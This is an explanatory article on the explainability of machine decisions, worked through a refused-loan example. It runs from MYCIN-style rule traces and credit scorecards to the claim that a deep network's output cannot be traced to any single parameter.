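# Explainability of deep learning systems: from rules to statistical models to deep networks, and why decisions cannot be traced to single parameters

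## What it means to trace a machine's decision

Explainability is the extent to which people can find out and understand why a computer system produced a particular output. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, dates research on it to the 1970s and attributes its revival to deep learning, the technique behind today's language models and image recognisers. Between those two periods, programmers moved from rule-based systems to simple statistical models and then to deep networks. In a rule-based system, a person writes down the conditions for each outcome. In a simple statistical model, a person picks the facts that matter, and a calculation on past data sets one number for each. In a deep network, the calculation sets all the numbers, and there are a great many of them. The network that Geoffrey Hinton's group entered in the 2012 ImageNet photo-labelling contest had 60 million, according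 to Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*. The largest language models now have trillions.

Engineers want explanations to find faults. People affected by automated decisions want them too, and European data protection law entitles them, in some cases, to information about the logic behind those decisions. Both groups often speak of "tracing" a decision to its source, but they do not always mean the same thing.

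### A refused loan and one neuron

Suppose a loan applicant earns 40,000 a year and has debts equal to 50% of that income. A computer system refuses the application, and the applicant asks why.

The system contains a model, which is a function that takes numbers describing the applicant and returns another number, in this case a refusal score that the lender compares with a cut-off. The input features are the measured facts about the applicant, here income and debt. The parameters are the numbers stored in the model that determine how it calculates the score from the features. Unlike the features, they stay the same from one applicant to the next until someone retrains or edits the model.

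A neural network combines many copies of one small calculation, called a neuron. According to *Neural networks*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, a neuron multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

Suppose one neuron receives the applicant's income in tens of thousands (4) and the debt as a fraction of income (0.5). Its weights are −0.5 for income and 6 for debt, and its bias is 0.5, all invented for the example. The sum is

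(−0.5 × 4) + (6 × 0.5) + 0.5 = −2 + 3 + 0.5 = 1.5

Most networks then put this sum through a nonlinearity. The standard one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The sum here is 1.5, so the neuron's activation, the number it produces for this applicant, is also 1.5. For someone with the same debt ratio and an income of 80,000, the sum would be −4 + 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the activation would be 0.

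*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines a function f as linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and if f(cx) = c·f(x) for any constant c. A function that breaks either condition is nonlinear. ReLU breaks the first. Applied to 3 and −2 separately, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but applied to their sum it gives 1. Networks need a nonlinearity because, as the Google course points out, linear calculations on the output of linear calculations are themselves linear. Without one, a tall stack of neurons could compute only what a single weighted sum can.

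Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input features and the output are called hidden layers. Google's example has three inputs, four hidden neurons and one output, which makes 21 parameters: three weights and a bias for each hidden neuron, plus four weights and a bias for the output. The same design with only income and debt as inputs has 17. In that network, only the hidden neurons receive income and debt directly, and the output neuron receives their four activations. In a deeper network, every layer after the first hidden layer likewise works on the activations of the layer before it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how the first layers of an image network tend to detect edges and simple shapes after training, while deeper layers tend to combine these into faces or objects. Programmers do not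 specify these features.

Training produces the weights. It starts from initial values, often random, and runs the network on past cases with known answers (for a lender, past loans and whether borrowers repaid them). A loss function measures how far the outputs are from those answers. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. When training stops, the weights, whether 17 or a trillion, are fixed, and the lender can use the model.

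### Records, contributions and reasons

In its most minimal sense, tracing a decision means producing an execution record, a complete list of the operations that led to the output. For the 17-parameter loan network, this record would be short. Each of the four hidden neurons takes two multiplications, two additions and one application of ReLU, and the output takes four multiplications and four additions. The total is 28 steps, plus the comparison with the cut-off. A person could repeat them by hand and arrive at the same refusal.

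The only relevant difference with a large network is that the list is longer. If a language model picks its next word partly by chance, the record must also include the random numbers, which a computer can store too. An investigator with the weights and the input can rerun a network as often as they like. *The Guardian* was therefore wrong about the steps when it called it "quite impossible to reconstruct the process" by which networks reach their conclusions, in a 2019 editorial that *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) reproduces. The editorial contrasted networks with crashed airliners, whose last steps investigators can in theory piece together, but nobody can rerun an airliner's last flight. Its separate complaint that networks act for reasons nobody outside can comprehend is much better.

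A contribution, the share of an output credited to one part of the model, is more demanding than a record. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) gives a usable definition, in which each component of the model, whether a large block or a single parameter, gets a score for the case at hand. The scores are good if they predict the effect of ablation, which means removing some of the components. The output should then be close to the sum of the remaining components' scores. This holds automatically in a linear model, because each component is one weight times its input and the output is the sum of the components.

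The worked neuron shows that a complete record of a computation may not settle how much each input contributed. Before the ReLU, the terms were −2 for income, 3 for debt and 0.5 for the bias. One natural method credits debt with the value of its term, 3. Another removes that term and measures the change in the activation. The sum falls to −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the activation drops from 1.5 to 0 and debt gets credit for 1.5. Both figures follow correctly from the same record, and nothing in it favours one over the other, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing the credit and defend that choice. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions* makes the general point that, for a complicated model, there is no obvious reason in advance why fixed scores that simply add up should predict the effect of removing parts, so whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

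Researchers do compute the contributions of components inside large networks. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sorts the methods into those that alter a component and observe the output, those that use gradients (the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes) to estimate the same effect with less computation, and those that fit a simple linear model to the effects. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a way to learn contribution scores for the representations and weights of language models. Researchers still disagree about how well such scores predict and how useful they are to the people who read them.

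The applicant wants a reason, meaning an explanation of why the system produced this output and not another, in terms a person can understand and check. For example, the lender might say, "Your debts are 50% of your income, and we refuse anyone above 40%. At 40%, you would have had the loan." This is a reason if the system really works that way. The applicant can dispute the 50% figure, or pay off some debt and apply again.

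A contribution can fall well short of this. If the refusal score was 2.0, the cut-off was 1.0, and the third hidden neuron supplied 1.4 of the 2.0, the figure of 1.4 is exact, because the output neuron just adds up what it receives. But it is of no use to the applicant, because nobody has established what the third hidden neuron responds to. Names for the parts help, though they may not be enough for every reader. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, observe that the weights of even a linear model will probably mean nothing to a layperson, although a reasonably skilled user can follow how such a model gets from data to result. A loan officer who sees "debt: 3.0" knows which fact to look at and can explain it to the customer. A loan officer who sees "hidden neuron 3: 1.4" understands the decision no better than the customer does, and neither does the engineer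 who trained the network, without further work. Preece writes that a trace of rules may or may not help a developer or a user, but a set of weights in a multi-layer network "is unlikely to be informative to anyone".

To trace a machine's decision, a reason has to be true of the computation as well as sensible. Preece starts from the common definition of an explanation as a reason or justification, but Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish justifications from accounts of the mechanism. Their example is a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. Someone can justify the stop as lawful and safe without knowing how the car's software turned a camera image into braking. Similarly, a bank clerk could correctly defend the loan refusal as prudent even if the model had responded to something else.

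A decision can also have a clear reason without being divisible into contributions from each factor. Suppose a written rule refuses anyone who both earns under 45,000 and owes more than 40% of income. An applicant is refused because both conditions hold, and would have avoided refusal under this rule by either earning at least 45,000 or owing no more than 40%. Asking what percentage of the refusal was due to income therefore has little meaning.

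Any computer program's execution can be recorded, so a claim that tracing fails for deep networks must be about contributions or reasons. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, write that the people who build these systems have a complete description of a network in its weights and elementary operations, but cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog beyond pointing to these. Berkouk and colleagues similarly describe a "black box" as a system whose long sequence of elementary operations can be written out but does not correspond to any idea its developers had about the task.

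### Two questions about the same parameters

The applicant's "why?" can also be a question about how the network got its weights, such as why this neuron has a weight of 6 for debt and not 2. That depends on the initial weights, the past loans in the training data, and the updates made during training. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which concerns the finished function, from learning opacity, which concerns how the weights changed during training. They argue that training behaves like the complex systems studied in natural science, because it is sensitive to its starting weights and data and full of feedback, and that some learning opacity may be impossible to remove without changing how networks learn.

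Lillicrap and Kording argue that people do understand the learning procedure, which fits in under 100 lines of code and which they teach to students. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite view above, because one can completely understand a rule for updating weights and still be unable to say why applying it a million times to a particular dataset produced the weights it did.

From here on, the question is the applicant's: why did the network, with its current parameters, produce this output? This can be answered without knowing how training produced those parameters. Two networks with identical parameters would refuse the same applicants for the same reasons, even if they had been trained differently.

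### The thesis

The claim to test is that no single parameter in a deep network contributes to a decision in a way that can be stated as a reason for it.

To say that a decision cannot be traced to a single parameter means that no one can pick out one stored number and explain, in words the applicant could check, what it had to do with the refusal. This is a narrower claim than the common remark that deep networks are inexplicable. A parameter still has effects that anyone can calculate. For example, changing the debt weight in the worked neuron from 6 to 4 lowers the activation from 1.5 to 0.5. The reasons for a decision could also attach to something larger than a parameter, such as a neuron or a group of weights. The debt weight is about as easy to explain as any weight in a network, because it connects a named fact, the debt, to an unnamed neuron. Most weights in a deep network connect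 one unnamed neuron to another.

Versions of the claim that a deep network's decision cannot be traced to single parameters have been common since at least the late 2010s, but the reasons given for it differ. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) argues that examining the inference process does not explain a deep network's decision, although it would explain a decision tree's, and cites the growing number of parameters and the variety of interacting design choices. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that the parameters do not represent anything tangible. Another popular explanation is that nonlinearities are composed layer upon layer.

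Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that if a task consists of a vast number of small facts about the world, there may be no short account of how to do it, whatever kind of machine does it. They note that three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, but nobody knows a compact set of rules for judging a position in Go. Researchers cannot readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and a person cannot read even a network of that size. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet come to understand an ImageNet network, since its investigators have all the information and can run any experiment they want. The conjecture also applies better to a whole skill than to a single output, since a commentator can often explain one move in Go even though no one can fit the whole skill on a page.

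The claim that decisions cannot be traced to single parameters was disputed again in late 2026, after Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) contested this conclusion. A neuron combines many weights, so even if Cammarata is right about neurons, it remains to be shown that any one of those weights can be understood on its own.

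## Rule-based systems: the explanation is the list of rules that fired

An expert system is a program that applies specialists' knowledge to problems in their field. In a rule-based expert system, programmers store that knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion". A separate program, the inference engine, finds the rules whose conditions hold and "fires" them, which means it adds their conclusions to the facts of the case. It repeats this until it reaches a decision. If the engine also records which rules fired and which facts satisfied them, the system can print that record as an explanation.

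A lender could write the loan refusal as two rules:

Rule 1: IF the applicant earns less than 45,000 AND owes more than 40% of income, THEN the repayment risk is high.

Rule 2: IF the repayment risk is high AND nobody guarantees the loan, THEN refuse the application.

The applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 50% meets both conditions of Rule 1, so Rule 1 fires. Its conclusion is a condition of Rule 2, which also fires because there is no guarantor. These two steps are both a record of what the system did and the reason for the refusal. The decision can also be traced to a single stored number, the 40% debt threshold in Rule 1. Somebody chose that threshold, it means the same thing for every applicant, and if it had been 55%, this applicant would not have been refused.

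### MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to help physicians choose antibiotics, at first for blood infections and later for meningitis. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the project's papers and makes it unusually easy to see what MYCIN's explanations could and could not do. Physicians often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to weigh incomplete evidence about 120 possible organisms and pick drugs to cover the likely ones. It eventually had about 500 rules. Rule 9 is typical: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 out of a maximum of 1) that it is *Neisseria*.

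MYCIN worked by backward chaining, which means starting from a question and looking for rules that could answer it. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and tried to establish each rule's conditions. A condition could become a new question with its own rules. When no rule could supply an answer, the program asked the physician. A backward-chaining version of the loan system would start with whether to refuse the loan, move from Rule 2 to the repayment risk and then to Rule 1, and only then request the applicant's income and debts.

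*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how MYCIN stored this process as a "history tree". Each node held a question, the rules the engine tried on it, and whether each rule succeeded or which of its conditions failed. Programmers built the rules from about 60 standard functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence without anyone writing an explanation for it. The physician therefore read a translation of the rule the engine had executed.

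During a consultation, the physician could explore the tree with two commands. WHY moved up the tree, from a question to the reason for asking it. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues print, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The physician typed WHY, and the program displayed Rule 37. MYCIN had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under Rule 37, if the infection had also begun outside the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY displayed Rule 3, which used the family to identify the organism.

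HOW moved down the tree, from a conclusion to its grounds. When asked how it had established the organism's use of oxygen, the program cited Rule 27. When asked about the gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered. Physicians could also find out why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion, because the tree recorded which condition had blocked the relevant rule.

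### Certainty factors

The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules seldom offered firm conclusions. They would say that a finding "suggests" an organism. The programmers therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how much the conditions should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion, the program combines their factors with the formula

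CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

If two rules support the same conclusion with factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, because the second rule closes half of the gap between 0.6 and 1. The result is the same in either order and never exceeds 1. When one rule's conclusion is a condition of the next, the program multiplies, so a condition established at 0.8 and a rule with a factor of 0.5 yield a conclusion at 0.4. If a rule has several conditions joined by "and", the program uses the lowest of their values. MYCIN generally treated a condition at 0.2 or below as not established, mainly to spare physicians pointless questions.

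The certainty factor stored with a rule can be hard to interpret, even when the rule itself is readable. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, most factors combined the probability of a conclusion with the costs and benefits of acting on it, and some also reflected the rule author's doubts about the rule. For example, MYCIN's rule for burned patients singled out *Pseudomonas* from several possible organisms because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A physician who read that rule could not tell how much of its factor reflected likelihood and how much reflected danger. The experts were not willing or able to supply the two quantities separately, according to the book's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*.

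The exact values mattered little. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. When the only values allowed were 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended drugs changed in only three. One reason is that a single drug often works against many organisms. Another is that MYCIN's chains of rules were short and a single rule often settled a question, so errors had few chances to accumulate.

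A more serious flaw is that the combination formula assumes the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the conclusion is true, as Heckerman (2016) shows in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. He gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died at Chernobyl. Three reports from one source are much weaker evidence than three from separate sources, but the formula gives the same total for both. A lender would make the same mistake if two credit agencies reported the same missed payment and the formula combined rules with factors of 0.6 and 0.5 into a certainty factor of 0.8 for refusal.

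Heckerman's other example concerns a burglar alarm. The rule "if the alarm sounds, there is a burglary" seems sensible with a factor of 0.99. Then the owner hears on the radio about an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. This news makes it more likely that the alarm sounded but less likely that there was a burglar. The rules, however, use the increased belief in the alarm to increase belief in a burglary. Each step in the trace would accurately report what the program did, but the conclusion would still be wrong. Heckerman explains that an uncertain rule, unlike a logical one, may no longer hold once one learns something else. Readers of a MYCIN trace could judge each rule separately, but that is not always enough when the evidence is uncertain.

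### A blind test against physicians

MYCIN nevertheless prescribed well. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues had a physician who did not know the program's methods select ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment based on a summary of each case. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one prescriber was a computer program.

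The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the Stanford faculty, 62.5% for the best faculty member, 57.5% for the actual treatments, and 30% for the student. MYCIN never missed a treatable organism, while the other prescribers missed one seven times in total, including three times by the student.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are not many. The ratings differed significantly across the ten prescribers as a group, but MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists than that it beat them. The raters saw only prescriptions, so the study did not test MYCIN's explanations. MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, so there is no evidence from practice about whether WHY and HOW helped physicians catch its mistakes.

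### What the trace left out

Teaching medical students was a harder test of MYCIN's explanations. Clancey tried it with GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, reports that the rules lacked much of what a student needs. One rule is not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. That reason appears nowhere in the rule base, so MYCIN could only display the rule when asked about it. A physician who knows the reason also knows when to ignore the rule, for instance when the infection might kill the child.

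MYCIN's rules did not state their strategy either. One rule applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, among other conditions. Being over 17 is not evidence for the organisms that the rule suggests. The rule writers included the age condition because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, and it kept the program from asking about a child's drinking. In a trace, however, the two conditions look alike. The order of MYCIN's questions could be even more misleading. A student might think the program considered one possibility before another for a medical reason, when it had only tried the rules in the order the programmers had entered them.

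The trace still accurately explains the output, but it gives no reason to accept the rules. Similarly, the refused applicant knows that the lender's limit is 40%, but not whether the lender chose it after studying past defaults or copied it from a competitor. An applicant would need that information to judge whether the limit is fair, but not to correct a wrong debt figure.

MYCIN had a slot where programmers could type a justification for each rule, but the engine did not use this text, so nothing ensured that it matched the rule. Swartout observed in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) that programmers need the knowledge that justifies a program only while they are writing it, and that the finished code does not contain it. His system, XPLAIN, addressed this by writing the advisory program itself and recording its choices.

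Swartout used XPLAIN to build an adviser on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. An expert supplied facts about the body, for example that too much calcium in the blood makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythms that digitalis can cause. The expert also supplied general principles of treatment, such as lowering the dose when something else adds to a drug's dangers. XPLAIN combined these to derive a specific instruction to check calcium and reduce the dose if it was high. If a physician asked why calcium mattered, the system could go back through the derivation and give the medical cause. Swartout and others developed the approach further in Explainable Expert Systems, a framework that came out of a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA in 1991, according to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020).

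XPLAIN's method addresses the problem of the tetracycline rule well, because the justification and the code come from the same source and cannot easily become inconsistent. However, it requires much more of the expert, who has to supply a theory of the subject as well as a set of rules, and the reasons it records can still be bad ones. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, came to regard such justifications as accounts of why somebody wrote a rule, which help others to interpret and improve it but do not prove it correct.

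### Too many rules, and not enough

MYCIN's 500 rules were already hard to maintain. When Clancey reorganised them into a successor, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what some of the conditions were for. Commercial systems grew much larger. XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began in the late 1970s, checked customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers and worked out how the parts should fit together. It started with fewer than 1,000 rules and had about 6,200 by 1987. Digital's engineers were changing roughly half of them every year as the company released new products.

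Each XCON rule was still readable, and so in principle was the list of rules that had fired for one order. But an engineer who wanted to change a rule had to foresee its effects on thousands of others, and the trace of a past order was little help with that. People can thus explain each decision a system makes without understanding the system as a whole. Digital eventually rewrote XCON in a more structured language that made the purpose of each group of rules explicit, much as Clancey had recommended for MYCIN.

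MYCIN had no rules for some other cases. Clancey recalls an outbreak of fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the inland valley where the fungus lives. Unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could work this out, but MYCIN's rules did not allow for it. *Major Lessons from This Work* therefore recommends the rule-based method for narrow problems with a small, fixed vocabulary.

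Writing more rules was slow because experts often do not know how they reach their judgements. Clancey found that physicians asked to justify rules they followed every day very often could not, or gave hesitant rationalisations. Programmers called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Learning from data offers a way around it, since a hospital or bank may have thousands of past cases even if nobody can describe the pattern in them.

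Perception was even harder to capture in rules, because a rule needs conditions that someone can name, and a photograph reaches a computer as a grid of brightness values. People recognise a cat at a glance, but nobody has managed to write usable conditions on those values that distinguish cats from dogs. MYCIN avoided the problem by leaving perception to people. Its explanations could end in "You said so" because someone had looked through a microscope, seen a rod-shaped bacterium and typed "rod". Beaudouin and colleagues argue more broadly that rule-based and other symbolic methods had difficulty with large amounts of real-world data, which is where neural networks later did best.

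### Deep Blue was not a list of rules

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was mostly a search program, although popular histories often present it as the high point of the rule-based approach, a machine that followed if-then rules anyone could read. It generated possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on, at more than 100 million positions a second, or at least 18 billion in three minutes. It scored the positions at the end of each line and chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would also play well.

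A full record of how Deep Blue chose one move would be far too long to read, even though people designed every part of the process. Deep Blue could display the line of play it expected, which might teach a strong player something. But the case for the move also depended on all the alternatives that had scored worse, and no short list of rules summarised them. To score a position, the machine essentially added up the values of the features it found there, rather than applying a chain of rules. IBM's team had chosen about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and given each a numerical value, mostly by hand.

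## Statistical models with few parameters: each coefficient belongs to a named feature

IBM's team set most of Deep Blue's values by hand. A lender can instead calculate such values from records of past loans, usually by logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Statisticians call the weights coefficients.

### The loan as a weighted sum

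A weighted sum can be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so logistic regression uses the sum to predict log-odds. The odds of repayment are the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean that repayment and default are equally likely, and positive log-odds mean that repayment is more likely.

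Suppose a lender's past loans yield this formula, with invented numbers:

log-odds of repayment = 0.5 + 0.03 × income in thousands − 0.05 × debt as a percentage of income

For the applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 50%, the sum is

0.5 + 1.2 − 2.5 = −0.8

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds z back into a probability, here about 31%. A lender that requires at least 50% would refuse the loan. If the applicant cut the debt to 30%, the debt term would shrink to −1.5, raising the sum to 0.2 and the probability to about 55%, enough for approval. At this income, the lender would accept a debt of up to 34%.

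As in any linear model, each term is its feature's contribution to the sum. Without the debt term, the sum would be exactly 2.5 higher, whatever the applicant earned. Each coefficient also belongs to a feature that a person chose and named in advance, so its meaning can be put into words. The debt coefficient means that every extra percentage point of debt lowers the log-odds by 0.05. The refusal can be traced to that one number, because the same applicant would have received the loan if it had been 0.03.

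The terms add up only on the log-odds scale. Cutting debt from 50% to 30% always adds 1.0 to the log-odds, but the change in probability varies. This applicant's probability rises by 24 percentage points, while the probability for someone earning 140,000 rises by only 6, from 90% to 96%.

### Scorecards and reason codes

Lenders often turn such a model into a scorecard, a table that lists how many points an applicant gains or loses for each answer. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) gives an example. An applicant with a monthly income of up to 3,000 loses 4 points, and one with an income of 10,000 or more gains 5. An applicant who has never been 30 to 59 days late with a payment gains 8 points, one who has been that late once loses 13, and one who has been that late more often loses 29.

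To build a scorecard, analysts first divide each feature into intervals. They then give each interval a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the ratio of its share of good borrowers to its share of defaulters. In Poretschkin's data, monthly incomes of 9,900 or more accounted for 13.7% of good borrowers and 8.7% of defaulters. The ratio is 1.56, so the weight of evidence is 0.45. Logistic regression then finds a coefficient for each feature's weights of evidence, and a final step converts the results into points. In Poretschkin's scorecard, 20 points double the odds of repayment, so 1.0 on the log-odds scale equals about 29 points.

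Analysts also work to keep scorecards readable. Poretschkin left out age and number of dependents for ethical reasons, and required each feature's weights of evidence to move steadily in one direction, with a few exceptions, such as missing values. Bruce Hoadley of the scoring company Fair, Isaac (now FICO) described similar practices in a comment printed with Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). From the 1960s, the company's engineers forced scores to fall as certain kinds of late payment increased, and shrank or enlarged some weights to compensate for known weaknesses in the data.

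Lenders can use the points to work out the main reasons for a refusal, which American law generally entitles applicants to know. In *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes two acceptable methods. Both give as reasons the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

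The choice can change the answer. With invented averages, the refused applicant's shortfalls would be:

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 50,000 | 40% | 9 | 14 |
| All applicants | 70,000 | 44% | 26 | 9 |

The first method gives debt as the main reason and the second gives income, although the model and the applicant are the same. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found a similar reversal in a simulation with a more complex model. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. The delinquency was the main reason for the low score when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, but credit use was the main reason when the comparison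 was with people who had passed despite similar delinquencies.

FICO attaches a code to each reason, such as 14 for "length of time accounts have been established". According to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, even people with excellent scores receive these codes, usually because they fell just short of the maximum for some factor. A code therefore identifies where a person lost points relative to a standard that somebody has to choose.

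Once the lender has chosen an applicant for comparison, it is easy to calculate how much each feature contributes to the gap between the two scores, as long as the model only adds. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows that each feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between the two applicants' values. If the model also multiplied income by debt, the product would belong to both features, and the lender would need another rule to divide it between them.

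### What "parametric" means

People sometimes call models like this one "parametric" to distinguish them from deep networks. This is confusing, because statisticians use the word for any model with a fixed set of parameters, including deep networks. They usually contrast parametric models with methods such as nearest neighbours, which keeps the past cases and compares each new case with the most similar ones.

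Poretschkin's own classification is more helpful here. In plain logistic regression, people choose the features and the formula, and the data determine only the coefficients. In a deep network, the data also determine the features that the later layers use. Berkouk and colleagues group regression with expert systems because the developers of a regression model know what its quantities stand for.

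A model can have many parameters and still tie each one to a named feature. Hoadley describes scorecards with about 100 characteristics, each divided into about 10 intervals, and separate weights for about 10 groups of customers. That makes about 10,000 weights, but each belongs to a named interval of a named characteristic. Each customer falls into one group and one interval per characteristic, so only about 100 weights affect that customer's score.

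The names also have to mean something to people. A logistic regression on a photograph could have one coefficient for each pixel, but "pixel 4,017 was too dark" is not a useful reason. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that searching for the smallest change to the input that alters the output gives very different results for different inputs. For a loan, the search can produce a useful statement about how much more the applicant would have to earn. For an image, it tends to produce a change to the pixels that people cannot see and that makes a network mislabel the picture.

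### Whether the coefficients explain anything

A coefficient describes exactly what the model does with a feature. It describes much less reliably how that feature relates to repayment, and it can be misleading when features overlap.

Suppose the lender records debt twice, as reported by credit agencies A and B. The two figures agree for almost all past borrowers, and the data on these borrowers determine only the sum of the two coefficients, −0.05. The split between them depends on the few borrowers for whom the agencies differ. Suppose these borrowers all earn 40,000 and have debts of 52% according to A and 50% according to B. If 31% of them repaid, the best fit gives A a coefficient of 0 and B a coefficient of −0.05. If 33% repaid, A's coefficient becomes +0.05 and B's becomes −0.10.

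Two more repayments per hundred borrowers are enough to make one of the debt terms positive. If both agencies report 50% for the refused applicant, the term for agency A is now +2.5 and the other is −5.0. They still add up to −2.5, so the lender still refuses the loan. But a loan officer who read the terms separately would tell the applicant that the debt reported by agency A had helped.

Removing one feature and measuring the effect does not solve the problem. Sudjianto and Burakov note that if two indicators record the same delinquency, removing either one loses no information, so each seems to contribute nothing. It is better to treat overlapping features as a group. Sudjianto and Burakov do this with a customer's balance, credit limit and percentage of the limit in use, since any two of these determine the third.

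The features in real scorecards overlap a great deal. A single missed payment can lead to several FICO reason codes, for how recent it was, how serious it was and how many accounts it affected. Hoadley built a scorecard with 162 weights, only one of which was statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. It still predicted slightly better than a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights, built for the same data. Overlap is a likely explanation, because it can leave the individual weights very uncertain while their sum is accurate.

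A missing feature can also distort a coefficient. Suppose each percentage point of debt really lowers the log-odds of repayment by 0.03, and an insecure job lowers them by 1.0. Suppose also that 60% of applicants with debts of 50% have insecure jobs, compared with 20% of those with debts of 30%. The two groups' log-odds then differ by roughly 1.0, with 0.6 from debt and 0.4 from jobs. If the lender does not record job security, the model will attribute the whole difference to debt, giving a coefficient of about −0.05. This is fine for predicting repayment but overstates the effect of debt.

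Researchers have drawn large conclusions from coefficients without paying enough attention to such problems. Breiman recalls a study of whether a university discriminated by gender in faculty salaries. The study used a linear model with gender and 25 measures of academic performance as inputs. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted it as strong evidence of discrimination. It would be strong evidence only if the model had the right form and the other variables captured everything else that affected pay.

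Even an accurate coefficient measures an association, and it may not predict the effect of changing the feature. If the applicant pays off the bank debt with an unrecorded loan from a cousin, the model's estimate rises from 31% to 55%, but the applicant is no more likely to repay. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of models that use past crimes to predict future ones, which can be perfectly readable even though the past crimes do not cause the future ones. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020) argue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that researchers usually need experiments as well as records to learn about causes.

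The coefficients are still useful to the applicant, who asked why the lender refused the loan. They explain that decision much better than they explain repayment. The statement "With debts of 34%, you would have had it" is true because the lender uses this model, whether or not debt causes default.

### Many good models, and forests of trees

Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent years as a consultant, thought his profession trusted readable models too much. His 2001 paper divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first assume that a fairly simple formula generated the data, estimate its coefficients and draw conclusions from them. Those in the second treat the process behind the data as unknown and look for the algorithm that best predicts new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and argued that their conclusions were often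 about their models rather than the world.

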